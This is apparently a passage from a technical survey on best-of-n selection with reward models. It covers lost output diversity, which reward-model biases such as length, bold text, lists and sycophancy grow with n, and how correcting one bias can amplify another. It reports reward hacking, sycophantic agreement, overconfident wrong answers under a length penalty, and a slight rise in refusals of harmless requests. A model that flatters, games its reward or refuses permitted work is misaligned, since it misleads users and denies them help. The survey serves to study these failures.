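Zhang, Yu and colleagues then derive the effect of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β. Among equally useful answers, training raises each answer's probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results to add up to 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

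The derivation doesn't apply to best-of-n, where only the ranking of the candidates matters. If all the candidates are equally useful, the typicality term alone decides the ranking, so any positive α has the same effect. Suppose a model tells four equally good jokes about coffee 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. With α equal to β, reinforcement learning raises the share of the most common joke from 40% to 53%. Best-of-4 returns that joke whenever it appears among the samples, which is 87% of the time, and best-of-16 does so more than 99.9% of the time.

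Real candidates also differ in usefulness, which weakens the effect. Suppose usefulness and typicality are independent and follow bell curves, and the typicality term has half the standard deviation of usefulness. The correlation between typicality and reward is then 0.45. The selected answer is on average 0.8 standard deviations more typical than the average candidate at n = 16, and 1.3 at n = 256. But 80% of the variance in typicality is unrelated to the reward, and selection leaves that part unchanged at any n. In this case, selection makes unusual answers rarer without reducing the output to a few stock responses.

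The HelpSteer result describes human ratings, not the scores of a trained reward model. A researcher could test whether best-of-n makes answers more typical by computing the log-probability of the winners at each n under a pretrained model not used in the selection. Nobody seems to have published this measurement.

### Pools that are already similar

The candidates may vary little even before selection. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and sampled 50 answers per prompt from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a prompt was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

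Schaeffer and colleagues point out that these similarities are hard to interpret without a suitable baseline. Using many of the original answers, they found that when two answers to the same prompt contain different ideas, their similarity is typically 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the answers still looked more alike than this baseline. But nobody had measured how similar people's answers to the same prompts would be.

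In their own sample, 80.5% of the metaphors about time compared it to a river. The rest included a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. If one model's answers had this mix, 97% of pools of 16 would contain at least one answer without a river. Selection could then nearly always pick a fresh image, or remove almost everything but rivers, depending on which the reward model scored higher.

For some questions, all the samples in the pool express the same idea. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding that, for 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a model's answers after preference training all had essentially the same meaning. It also describes names that recur in stories, such as Elara in stories by Google's Gemma models. Researchers traced another recurring pattern, a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's training data.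 A template like this can come from the base policy alone, regardless of what the reward model scores highly.

The pool is also narrower for some tasks than for others. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured within-prompt variety by distinct phrases, adjusted for length, at several stages of training. From the pretrained model to the final instruction-following one, the score fell from 1.09 to 0.72 for summaries of news articles, but only from 1.16 to 1.02 for stories. For one set of general instructions, it rose from 0.68 to 0.73. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models' outputs can be more varied than the data they are meant to match, in which case some narrowing would be an improvement.

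Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with the scores of six reward models. The reward models agreed with people much less on answers that people rated about equally. Part of this drop is automatic, because a correlation shrinks when the human ratings barely differ. The study didn't test best-of-n, but a reward model that separates equally good answers would lead best-of-n to keep choosing the same one. If two equally good jokes always score 2.1 and 2.0, the first always beats the second when both are in the pool, whereas a person might pick either.

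This could narrow the answers to one prompt without creating a template, as long as the reward model's arbitrary preferences differ from prompt to prompt. Templates spread when it gives higher scores to the same feature across prompts, as some reward models do with bold text or an opening such as "Sure". Several of the RL-trained policies studied by Eisenstein and colleagues came to format about half of their replies as lists. This shows how strongly a preference shared across prompts can affect replies, though best-of-n can select only lists that are already in the pool.

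### Training on the winners, round after round

Using best-of-n only at answer time does not change the base policy, so any lost variety returns when the developer stops selecting. But if the developer trains the next model on the winning answers, the loss carries over. The new model's ordinary answers resemble the previous model's winners, and selecting among them reduces variety again.

In an ideal case, training perfectly reproduces the winners' distribution for each prompt, and the reward model stays the same between rounds. The best of 16 winners, each the best of 16 answers, is then the best of 256 answers. More generally, k rounds with n candidates each produce the same output as a single round with n^k candidates. Three rounds at n = 16 are equivalent to best-of-4,096, although no round draws more than 16 answers to a prompt.

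With the reward model that favoured template A, one round at n = 16 reduces the effective number of templates from 4.0 to 3.9. A second round reduces it to 1.6 and a third to 1.3. A developer who checked for lost variety after the first round would probably find none.

Real training departs from this ideal because developers often retrain the reward model between rounds, which may change which answers it scores highly. The training set is also finite, so rare answers can vanish by chance. An answer with a 1% share has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 training examples, even if the developer picks them at random. An experiment on repeated selection should therefore include a control in which each round trains on randomly chosen answers instead of the highest-scoring ones.

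*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) includes this kind of comparison, using simple probability distributions instead of text. In one test, the data came from a heavy-tailed distribution with a spread of about 2.0. When each round added new samples to the old data without selection, the spread hardly changed. With selection, it fell to about 0.24, or almost to zero when new samples replaced the old ones. In a second test, the data had several clusters of unequal size. When selected samples replaced the old data, the smallest cluster disappeared in runs with 100 or 300 samples and nearly disappeared in runs with 500. When they were added to the old data instead, it shrank but did not disappear.

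The selection rule in these simulations kept samples close to a reference, so the loss of distant samples is unsurprising. A reward model that scored unusual answers highly could have the opposite effect for a while. The benefit of keeping old data should carry over to language models more reliably than this loss, because if half of every training set is the original model's answers, a model that imitates the set perfectly will use each template at least half as often as the original did.

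### When losing variety does harm

A narrower set of answers may be desirable, because much of the variety that best-of-n removes could be mistakes. If someone asks for 17 × 24, every selected answer should be 408, and a system that sometimes gave 398 would be more varied but worse.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) measures effective semantic diversity, which counts variety only among outputs that are good enough. Suppose ten ordinary answers to a request for a story idea contain eight different ideas, three of them usable, while ten best-of-n winners contain four different ideas, all usable. The number of different ideas has halved, but the user has four usable ideas to choose from instead of three.

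The reply works best when a question has one correct answer and best-of-n runs only at answer time. Even then, people may want several methods of reaching that answer, such as when teaching or checking a proof. Training creates a further problem. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems reduced the number of different answers a model tried, even on problems it had not yet solved. The researchers explain this as a side effect of concentrating on the right answers to solved problems. Training on best-of-n winners could plausibly have the same effect, but their experiments didn't test this.

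A model with less varied output is also a worse source of candidates. *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that the gains from best-of-n often level off because the candidates are too similar. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, increasing n cannot help. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues suggest that a supervised model may be a better choice than an RL-trained policy when a developer plans to select among samples.

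In creative work, individual users may not notice the loss of variety. A parent who asks for one bedtime story may be happier with the best-of-256 story than with an ordinary one, but if a thousand parents ask, they may all get the same plot. The same applies to business names, gift ideas and essay topics, which lose value when many people receive them. The loss affects brainstorming more directly, because one person asks for many answers and wants them to differ.

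Variety is essential when the outputs are supposed to represent a population, as when researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents. The base policy may already be too uniform for this. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, on prompts where the options should have been equally common, more than 94% of calls produced the same one. Best-of-n could distort even a perfect simulation. If 60% of people would answer yes and 40% no, the base policy reproduces that split, and the reward model scores "no" slightly higher, best-of-16 will answer "no" more than 99.9% of the time.

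## Which biases grow fastest

Of the traits with published measurements, length increases the most, and most of that increase seems to come before n = 16. This is weak evidence about which bias grows fastest, because nobody appears to have published curves for length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy on the same candidate pools, and the studies of single traits differ in nearly everything that affects the growth rate.

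### What sets the speed

Under the joint-normal formula, the drift of a trait such as word count at a given n depends on how much the trait varies among answers to the same prompt and on its correlation with the reward across those answers.

How much answers vary in length can matter as much as how strongly length correlates with score. In *PIKA*'s pools of five long answers, the standard deviation of length is about 11% of the average, assuming the rejected answer was always the lowest-scoring one. Singhal and colleagues' longest-of-8 averages imply 16% for Stack Exchange, 29% for WebGPT and 69% for the RLCD dialogues. If the correlation were 0.3 in each case, best-of-16 would make *PIKA*'s answers 6% longer and the RLCD answers 37% longer.

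For a yes/no trait, the starting frequency p determines both how much the trait varies (its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p))) and how much more common it can become. Here p is the trait's frequency for each prompt, not its average over all prompts.

A bias can also grow faster on some prompts than on others because their score distributions have different shapes. Shapira and colleagues plotted the scores of 128 answers to each of three prompts. Half the answers agreed with the user and half corrected them, and the distributions were skewed to different degrees. Two prompts with the same reward tilt can therefore show different rates of growth once n is large.

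How fast one trait grows also depends on which other traits the reward model favours. *Reward Bias Substitution* examined 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal dispute. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt. If a reward model favoured both length and agreement, its preference for length would make agreement grow more slowly with n on prompts like these.

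### A common trait, a rare one and a nearly universal one

Suppose three traits each raise an answer's score by one standard deviation, and scores otherwise follow a bell curve. An answer with one of these traits then outscores an answer without it 76% of the time. The traits differ only in how common they are among the candidates for each prompt.

| Rate at n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
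|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 86% | 92% | 95% |
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| 95% | 98.6% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

In percentage points, the common trait grows fastest at first. Best-of-2 adds 13 points to it, 2.5 to the nearly universal trait and 0.5 to the rare one. By n = 64, the rare trait has gained more points than the nearly universal one, which was already close to 100%. Between n = 64 and n = 256, the rare trait gains at least as many points as the common one. A ranking of traits by growth at n = 4 could therefore be wrong at n = 256, even with the same reward model and base policy.

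The order also depends on the measure. At n = 256, the rare trait is about ten times as common as at n = 1, while the common trait hasn't quite doubled. The change in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), is a fairer measure here because it depends less on the starting frequency. It is 3.0 for the common trait, 2.4 for the rare one and 3.2 for the nearly universal one, which is reasonably close for three traits that the reward model favours equally.

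A strong enough preference for a trait can outweigh its low starting frequency. If answers with the rare trait always scored highest, the trait would gain the most percentage points by n = 256.

### The published curves on one scale

The last column of the table below shows each published change per doubling of n, as a compound percentage for length and in percentage points for yes/no traits.

| Trait | Source and base policy | Range of n | Change | Per doubling |
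|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | *AlpacaFarm*, LLaMA 7B | 1 to 16 | 278 to 570 characters | +20% |
| Length | *BiasReducer*, Qwen3-4B | 16 to 256 | 246 to 265 words | +1.9% |
| Length | *BiasReducer*, Llama-3.2-3B | 16 to 256 | 263 to 267 words | +0.4% |
| Length | Liu and colleagues, Gemma-2-9b-it | 8 to 64 | 3,072 to 2,992 characters | −0.9% |
| Bold text | Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-it | 1 to 256 | 42.8% to 51.9% | +1.1 points |
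| Lists | Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-it | 1 to 256 | 57.1% to 64.4% | +0.9 points |
| Sycophancy, three kinds | Sharma and colleagues, Claude 1.3 | 1 to 32 | One rose, two fell | – |
| Sycophancy about poems | Papadatos and Freedman, OpenChat-3.5 | 1 to 32 | Rose or fell, depending on reward model | – |

The papers measured growth under different conditions, so the last column can't be read as a ranking. *AlpacaFarm*'s 20% is about ten times the next largest figure for length, but its range starts at n = 1, while *BiasReducer*'s starts at n = 16. Under the joint-normal formula, an average doubling between 1 and 16 adds 1.7 times as much length as one between 16 and 256, even if nothing else differs. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as *AlpacaFarm*'s change of temperature, shorter starting answers and different reward model.

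The gap widens when growth is measured per nat of KL divergence instead of per doubling. The first four doublings of n add an average of 0.46 nats each, and the next four add 0.68. Under the formula, growth per nat is therefore about 2.5 times as fast between n = 1 and 16 as between 16 and 256, so growth looks even slower in a study that starts at n = 16.

Measurement error also affects the comparison. Counts of words or bold markers are almost exact, but measuring sycophancy requires a judge. If the judge detects only half of the sycophantic answers and has no false positives, the measured drift will be half the true drift.

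Standard deviations would allow a better comparison between length and formatting, but none of the studies in the table reports how much length varies among answers to the same prompt. For a yes/no trait, the frequency is enough for a rough conversion, which gives a rise of 0.18 standard deviations for bold text and 0.15 for lists from n = 1 to n = 256. With the within-prompt correlation of about 0.28 between length and reward implied by *PIKA*'s figures, length would rise by 0.5 standard deviations by n = 16 and 0.8 by n = 256, if the relationship stays linear. Length could therefore easily grow faster than bold text even if the reward model only modestly prefers longer answers. But this compares a prediction for one reward model with a measurement for another, and some newer reward models favour shorter answers.

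### Several traits on one pool

Zhang and colleagues came closest to comparing two biases directly. They used one reward model to select from one set of pools, and counted both bold text and lists. Bold text gained 1.8 points more than lists, a difference that could well be due to chance. They had also built both preferences into the reward model and adjusted their relative strength, so the result is weak evidence about reward models trained on ordinary data.

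*BiasReducer* used a single prompt to have the judge label each answer for needless verbosity, sycophancy and unsupported confidence. Of these, its best-of-n results cover only verbosity. For one base policy, the share of verbose answers was the same at n = 256 as at n = 16, while average length rose by 8%. So two measures of almost the same trait can seem to grow at different rates.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) measured four features in a single pool of answers to maths problems: length, the number of equation markers, whether the answer had a boxed result, and whether software could extract a final answer. It compared the top 1%, 5% and 10% of answers by score with the rest. In the answer-only condition, where selection by reward failed, the top 1% were shorter than the rest, had 0.88 fewer equation markers on average (95% interval 0.23 to 1.56), and were less likely to have a boxed or extractable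 final answer.

Those contrasts give a prediction for large n because about 92% of best-of-256 winners come from the top 1%. If equation markers were equally common throughout that group, best-of-256 would reduce their number by about 0.8 per answer. The features are hard to rank against each other, since one is a logarithm, one is a count and two are yes/no. According to the paper, such associations don't identify what the reward model responds to. When the researchers used masking, the contrasts for correctness and final-answer markers reversed.

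Reinforcement learning studies sometimes track more traits. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) measured length, bullet lists, self-praise and attempts to keep the user talking, all on the same prompts.

Tests of reward models suggest there may be no general ranking of which biases grow fastest. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, split the pairs in RewardBench by whether the better answer had more or less of a trait. A reward model that relies on the trait should be more accurate when the better answer has more of it. For length, this difference in accuracy was 17 points for the reward model FsfairX but less than 1 point for another, GRM. For word overlap with the prompt, it was 2 points for GRM and 3 points in the opposite direction for FsfairX. Their results for bold text are too uncertain to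 use, because accuracies of exactly 67% and 100% in one group suggest that it contained only a few pairs.

Of the remaining traits, exclamation marks had the largest gap with both models, at 20 points for FsfairX and 9 for GRM. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs, FsfairX gave the version with an exclamation mark the higher score only 28.5% of the time. Probably either exclamation marks accompany other features that FsfairX scores highly, or the pairs in one group were harder. Exclamation marks could therefore become more common under best-of-n even if the reward model slightly lowers scores for them.

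*BiasReducer* also ranked seven traits by their influence on reward scores, combining the covariance between each trait's internal signal and the reward with the effect of removing that signal. For one small Skywork reward model, sycophancy ranked first on RM-Bench-Hard, while length ranked first on Chatbot Arena answers chosen because style and preference conflicted. The rankings also varied between reward models. A single order is therefore unlikely to hold for all prompts and reward models, though these rankings don't predict drift directly because they pool answers to different prompts.

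### An experiment that would settle the order

A suitable experiment would draw 2,048 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from each of two unrelated base policies. The total, about 4 million answers, is roughly four times as many as Aouad and colleagues sampled. The weighted estimate from the WebGPT appendix would give every trait's curve from n = 1 to n = 256. If the true drift varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the error at n = 256 for a trait found in half of the answers would be about ±1.5 points for each base policy.

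The researchers would measure word count, bold text, lists, hedges, assertive wording and agreement with the user in the same answers. Half of the prompts should state a belief, sometimes a correct one, because sycophancy can't occur without a belief to agree with. To rank sycophancy against length, the researchers should use only the prompts with a false belief. Software can count most of the traits, but agreement needs a judge, which would be expensive for 4 million answers. At n = 256, the 41 highest-scoring answers in each pool carry over 99% of the weight, so the judge could label those and a random sample of the rest.

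At least five reward models should score every answer, including an older one that favours length, a recent one trained on curated data, and one trained on synthetic preferences. Two more should differ from each other only in their random seeds. If the order of the traits differed between those two, a difference in order between the others would mean little.

**Controls.** The n = 1 baseline must come from the same candidate pools as the larger samples, at the same temperature. To check the software, candidates could be scored at random, which should produce no drift in any trait. A planted preference would test how sensitive the measurements are. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* planted one in reinforcement learning by adding half a standard deviation to the reward whenever an answer contained the word "absolutely". If 1% of candidates contain the chosen word and scores follow a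 bell curve, the same bonus should raise its frequency to about 2% at n = 16 and just under 4% at n = 256.

The researchers should choose how to measure growth before seeing the results, since percentage points and log-odds can rank the same traits differently. Measuring growth in standard deviations within each prompt would put word counts and yes/no traits on one scale. The researchers could estimate how certain the ranking is by resampling the prompts many times and reporting how often each ranking occurs. The five reward models would all score the same answers, so their results wouldn't count as five independent experiments. *Whether or Where?* also avoids treating six sets of reward-model results on a shared pool as independent.

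The researchers should also rank the traits by growth separately for n = 1 to 16 and n = 16 to 256. A trait that rises quickly and then levels off matters most to a developer who samples a few answers per prompt, but a rare trait that starts slowly may matter more to one who samples hundreds.

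## What is selected after one bias is corrected

A developer who finds that a reward model overvalues length can subtract points for length. Best-of-n then returns the answer with the highest adjusted score, and that answer may rank first because of something else the reward model overvalues, such as agreement with the user. *Reward Bias Substitution* is named after this outcome.

### How subtracting one trait can raise another

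Many corrections have the form

new reward = old reward − coefficient × trait.

The coefficient estimates how much the old reward depends on the trait. Researchers can obtain it from a linear regression of a fixed set of answers' scores on several traits. If the coefficient for length is one point per 100 words, the correction subtracts that amount. Repeating the regression on the same answers with the corrected scores then gives a length coefficient of zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so the correction looks complete.

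Suppose a reward is length + ½ × agreement + quality, with each part measured in standard deviations among answers to the same prompt. The three parts are unrelated in the fixed test set, so the corrected reward, ½ × agreement + quality, has no correlation with length there. But in the base policy's candidate pools, longer answers tend to agree with the user less (a correlation of −0.5). If everything is normally distributed, best-of-16 produces the following drift, in standard deviations.

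| Reward | Length | Agreement | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1.00 | 0 | +1.34 |
| Length subtracted | −0.40 | +0.79 | +1.58 |

With the original reward, the preference for length exactly cancels the preference for agreement, because the long answers selected tend to disagree. Subtracting length removes this offset, so the selected answers become more agreeable. They also become shorter than average, because agreeable answers tend to be short. Neither change shows up on the test set.

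The correction would raise the drift in agreement from +0.59 to +0.79 even if length and agreement were uncorrelated in the pools too. Once length no longer affects which candidate is selected, agreement and quality affect the selection more.

Some change in other traits is therefore almost unavoidable with best-of-n, and its size matters more than whether it occurs. *Reward Bias Substitution* sets a strict standard, counting a correction as fully successful only if quality rises and no other unwanted trait changes by more than measurement noise. In the example, quality rises from +1.34 to +1.58, and a developer might reasonably accept some extra agreement for that gain. Quality can also fall, for example if longer answers in the pools are usually better and the old reward favored good answers partly because of their length.

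The paper proves that no score computed on a fixed test set can reliably tell these cases apart, even if it uses the true quality of every test answer. The proof varies only the base policy, with the reward model, correction and test set fixed. Quality rises with two of the four base policies and falls with the other two. Within each pair, the correction changes another unwanted trait with one policy but not the other. The proof concerns reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but the same problem arises in best-of-n whenever traits are correlated differently in the test set and in the pools.

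### Two length corrections under best-of-64

*Reward Bias Substitution* also reports a best-of-n test of two published length corrections. The researchers sampled 64 answers per prompt from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, and used five reward models to select from them before and after each correction. They fitted the corrections on one set of prompts and tested them on a separate set of 512 from AlpacaEval and 807 from GSM8K.

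One correction, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), fits a curve to the relationship between score and length. For each answer, it fits a straight line to the scores of the answers closest in length, giving the nearest ones the most weight. The line's value at that answer's length is the expected score. The method then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. The corrected reward is the original score minus the expected score, so an answer does well only if it outscores other answers of similar length, including answers to different prompts.

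The other correction, by Fein and colleagues, works inside the reward model. For AlpacaEval, they took the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt and averaged the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the long and short answers. The correction removes the component along this average difference from an answer's representation before the reward model computes its score.

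On AlpacaEval, the calibration reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, and the correlations within prompts look quite different. The length-adjusted win rates in the table measure how often a judge preferred the answer chosen after the correction to the one chosen before it.

| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
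|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, score and length were negatively correlated within prompts for all four newer reward models, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than the original one. A fit pooled across prompts can easily overcorrect in this way. Suppose the score rises by 0.5 points per 100 words across all prompts, mostly because detailed questions get long answers and high scores, but by only 0.1 points among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting 0.5 points per 100 words then leaves a penalty of 0.4 points per 100 words within each prompt.

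On GSM8K, the calibration left a positive correlation between length and score within prompts for all five reward models. When prompts are pooled, longer solutions may score lower, because harder problems tend to get longer solutions and lower scores. Subtracting that trend would then add points for length. The same correction can therefore favour short answers on one set of prompts and long answers on another.

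The effects on quality were mostly small. With the calibration, win rates ranged from 48.2% to 51.2%, and two were significantly below 50%. Average accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, mainly because accuracy with the AllenAI model dropped from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the length direction raised the AlpacaEval win rate significantly above 50% for four of the five reward models. It also raised average GSM8K accuracy to 62.8%, but nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. Accuracy with the other four changed by at most 0.2 points.

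The AllenAI model is the most awkward case. Removing the length direction brought its correlation with length within prompts almost to zero, yet the judge preferred the new selections only 46.2% of the time. This shows that a correction can pass a pooled test and still fail under selection. Perhaps the model's mild preference for short answers had been useful, or perhaps another unwanted trait took over. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations or identify any other traits that grew, because the researchers measured only length and quality.

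The comparison warrants caution because Fein and Lamparth worked on both the re-evaluation and the method that came out ahead. The researchers also left the calibration's adjustable strength at its default. Small differences in length-controlled win rates may still reflect length. In one earlier test, telling a model to write longer or shorter answers moved its rate between 23% and 29%.

### A length penalty during training

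The clearest evidence that other traits can change comes from reinforcement learning, not best-of-n. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward was the score from Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

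| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

TriviaQA asks factual questions that the model answers in its own words, while MMLU is multiple choice. With the largest penalty, answers became shorter and MMLU accuracy held steady, but the model got far more TriviaQA questions wrong while stating slightly higher confidence. Training without a penalty caused neither the additional errors nor the higher confidence, so the penalty was responsible. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction worked.

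The researchers describe this as pressure moving from length to confidence. They argue that models often hedge and elaborate when they are unsure, so a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score low. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of those 19 extra points came from a fall in accuracy. The researchers didn't test whether the reward came to depend more on confidence, or whether the trained model declined to answer more often. The accuracy estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 29% to 52%, and the experiment covers only one base policy and one reward model.

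Best-of-n with the same penalty might not have this effect. GRPO changed the model's weights using general prompts, and the changes carried over to trivia questions that the reward model never scored. Best-of-n doesn't change the base policy, so the penalty affects only the answers it helps to select. The penalty could still favour a short, confident, wrong answer over a longer, hedged, correct one when both are among the samples.

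Correcting many traits at once may not be enough either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reply to patients as a counsellor would. During training, a second language model found 20 bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, such as asking several questions at once. The researchers then retrained the reward model on its original data plus about 15,000 pairs in which the better reply had none of these habits.

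The retrained reward model scored 78.6% on the test set, against 78.5% before retraining. The replies of a new counselling model trained on it at first improved on an outside benchmark and then got worse, while the reward kept rising. The bad habits in this run were mostly different from the original 20. A second run with the old reward model might also have produced some new habits by chance, but a related run that used the old model for longer conversations produced several of the original habits again.

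### Short answers and agreement

A length penalty could also favour sycophancy if agreeable answers tend to be short. In the study of 14,375 answers about personal disputes on Reddit, a language model labelled 39% as endorsing the person's behaviour. After adjustment, these answers were 124.5 characters shorter than the rest (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0).

The study doesn't give the standard deviation of length among answers to the same prompt. If it were 400 characters, always picking the shortest of 16 answers would raise the share of endorsing answers from 39% to about 52%. A reward that only slightly favours brevity would raise it much less.

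The study shows only an association between length and agreement, because nobody changed one to see whether the other changed. Telling people they were wrong may take more words, since a tactful writer gives reasons and suggests what to do next. Shortening such an answer wouldn't turn it into an endorsement. The answers also came from eight models, so the pattern may not hold among samples from one base policy, and two of the models didn't show it. When the models gave a separate one-word verdict on who was at fault, siding with the person had no reliable link to the length of the full answer.

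The GRPO experiment tested more directly whether penalising length increases sycophancy, and found no significant effect. When the user questioned a correct answer, the model abandoned it 58% of the time after training without a penalty, 65% with the smaller penalty and 60% with the larger one. The rate was already 65% before training, which may have left little room for an increase. Caving in to a challenge is also different from endorsing someone's behaviour.

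### Corrections that improved the selected answers

Several corrections have worked under selection, at least on the traits that researchers measured. Fein and colleagues' method improved four reward models by removing the length direction. *BiasReducer* made selected answers shorter without lowering their rated quality, and Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophantic feedback by subtracting a sycophancy score.

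The survey of 30 works in *Reward Bias Substitution* shows a similar pattern. Twelve report better results from selection or training, five report lower quality in at least one setting, and the other thirteen don't isolate the correction's effect on output quality. One of the twelve, FiMi-RM, raised length-controlled win rates while shortening answers in all seven settings tested, including best-of-n. Another, CROME, is a rare case where researchers tracked an additional behaviour under best-of-n. At every n, the selected answers were refusals of harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than with the uncorrected reward model, a side effect small enough that it could easily be worth accepting.

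Most of the twelve measured no other unwanted traits in the resulting outputs, so their evidence doesn't show whether the improvement made some other bias worse.

### Testing a correction on selected answers

The paper's main advice is to run the corrected reward model in best-of-n or a short period of training, and to measure the outputs. For best-of-n this takes little extra compute, because both versions of the reward model can score the same candidate pools. The researchers recommend measuring the drift in each trait, and also measuring quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria, because a judge that does may score the same flaws highly.

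Varying the strength of the correction may also help. In the example with length and agreement, subtracting three quarters of the coefficient works better than subtracting all of it.

| Share of the coefficient subtracted | Length | Agreement | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | 0 | +1.34 |
| Three quarters | 0 | +0.61 | +1.62 |
| All | −0.40 | +0.79 | +1.58 |

With the weaker correction, selection doesn't change length, increases agreement less, and gives the best quality of the three. A developer who judged the correction by a regression on the test set would reject it, because a quarter of the length coefficient remains. If no strength improves quality, length was probably helping the reward model find good answers, and subtracting it does more harm than good. The developer should choose the strength on one set of prompts and check it on another, because the best of many settings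 will look better than it is on the prompts used to choose it.

Agreement still grows with the weaker correction, so the developer might subtract that too. If the reward consisted only of quality, length and agreement, subtracting the last two would make the winner depend only on quality. Real reward models, however, also respond to traits that nobody has listed. Automated searches like the one that found the preference for triple spaces can suggest more traits to measure, but finding no bias toward the measured traits doesn't rule out bias toward others.

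A test result applies only to the base policies tested. Length and agreement may be negatively correlated in one model's answers and unrelated in another's, so the researchers want the test to include at least two base policies. Even a correction that passes with all of them needs a new test when the developer switches to a different base policy.

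## How the selected answers compare with those of models trained by reinforcement learning

A developer can also use a reward model to train the base policy with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The trained policy then needs only one sample per prompt. Best-of-n is much easier to set up, so a developer might use it to predict which traits training will amplify. The prediction can be close, but the two methods use the scores differently, and training can change answers in ways that selection can't.

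### Rank and size of the score

The usual training objective favours a high average score and penalises KL divergence from the base policy:

average reward − KL/β.

The number β is the strength of the optimisation, since a larger β makes divergence cheaper. If training could produce any distribution of answers, the ideal one would give each answer the probability

base probability × exp(β × reward) / Z,

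where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a trait g, Shapira and colleagues derive

drift = Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) / Z.

This has the same form as their best-of-n formula, but with an exponential of the reward in place of a power of the reward quantile. Multiplying every reward by ten therefore leaves best-of-n unchanged but has the same effect on training as multiplying β by ten.

Suppose a base policy can give only three answers to a prompt, and the flattering one scores 8 points. The last column shows what changes if that answer scores 1.5 points instead.

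| Answer | Score | Base policy | Best-of-4 | Ideal training | Ideal training, flattery scores 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 60% | 13.0% | 39.4% | 49.1% |
| Long | 1 | 39% | 83.1% | 39.5% | 49.3% |
| Flattering | 8 | 1% | 3.9% | 21.1% | 1.6% |

With β = 0.434, ideal training has the same KL divergence as best-of-4, 0.48 nats. At this divergence, selection mostly favours longer answers, while training mostly favours flattery. Lowering the flattering answer's score from 8 to 1.5 leaves it ranked first, so best-of-4 returns it just as often, but its share under training falls from 21.1% to 1.6%. At n = 256, selection would favour flattery too, returning the flattering answer 92% of the time, because nearly every pool would contain it.

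Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning can change a trait's rate in opposite directions. In an earlier example, best-of-2 reduced the rate from 50% to 30% because most answers with the trait scored slightly low and only a few scored very high. Ideal reinforcement learning would increase the rate at any strength, because the few very high scores outweigh the many slightly low ones.

If scores follow a bell curve, best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning give similar results. Ideal training then raises the average score by √(2·KL) standard deviations. At the KL divergence of best-of-16, that is 1.92, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16 itself. If length has a correlation of 0.3 with reward and a standard deviation of 60 words, training would make answers about 34 words longer on average, and selection about 32. At the KL divergence of best-of-256, the increases would be about 54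 words from training and 51 from selection.

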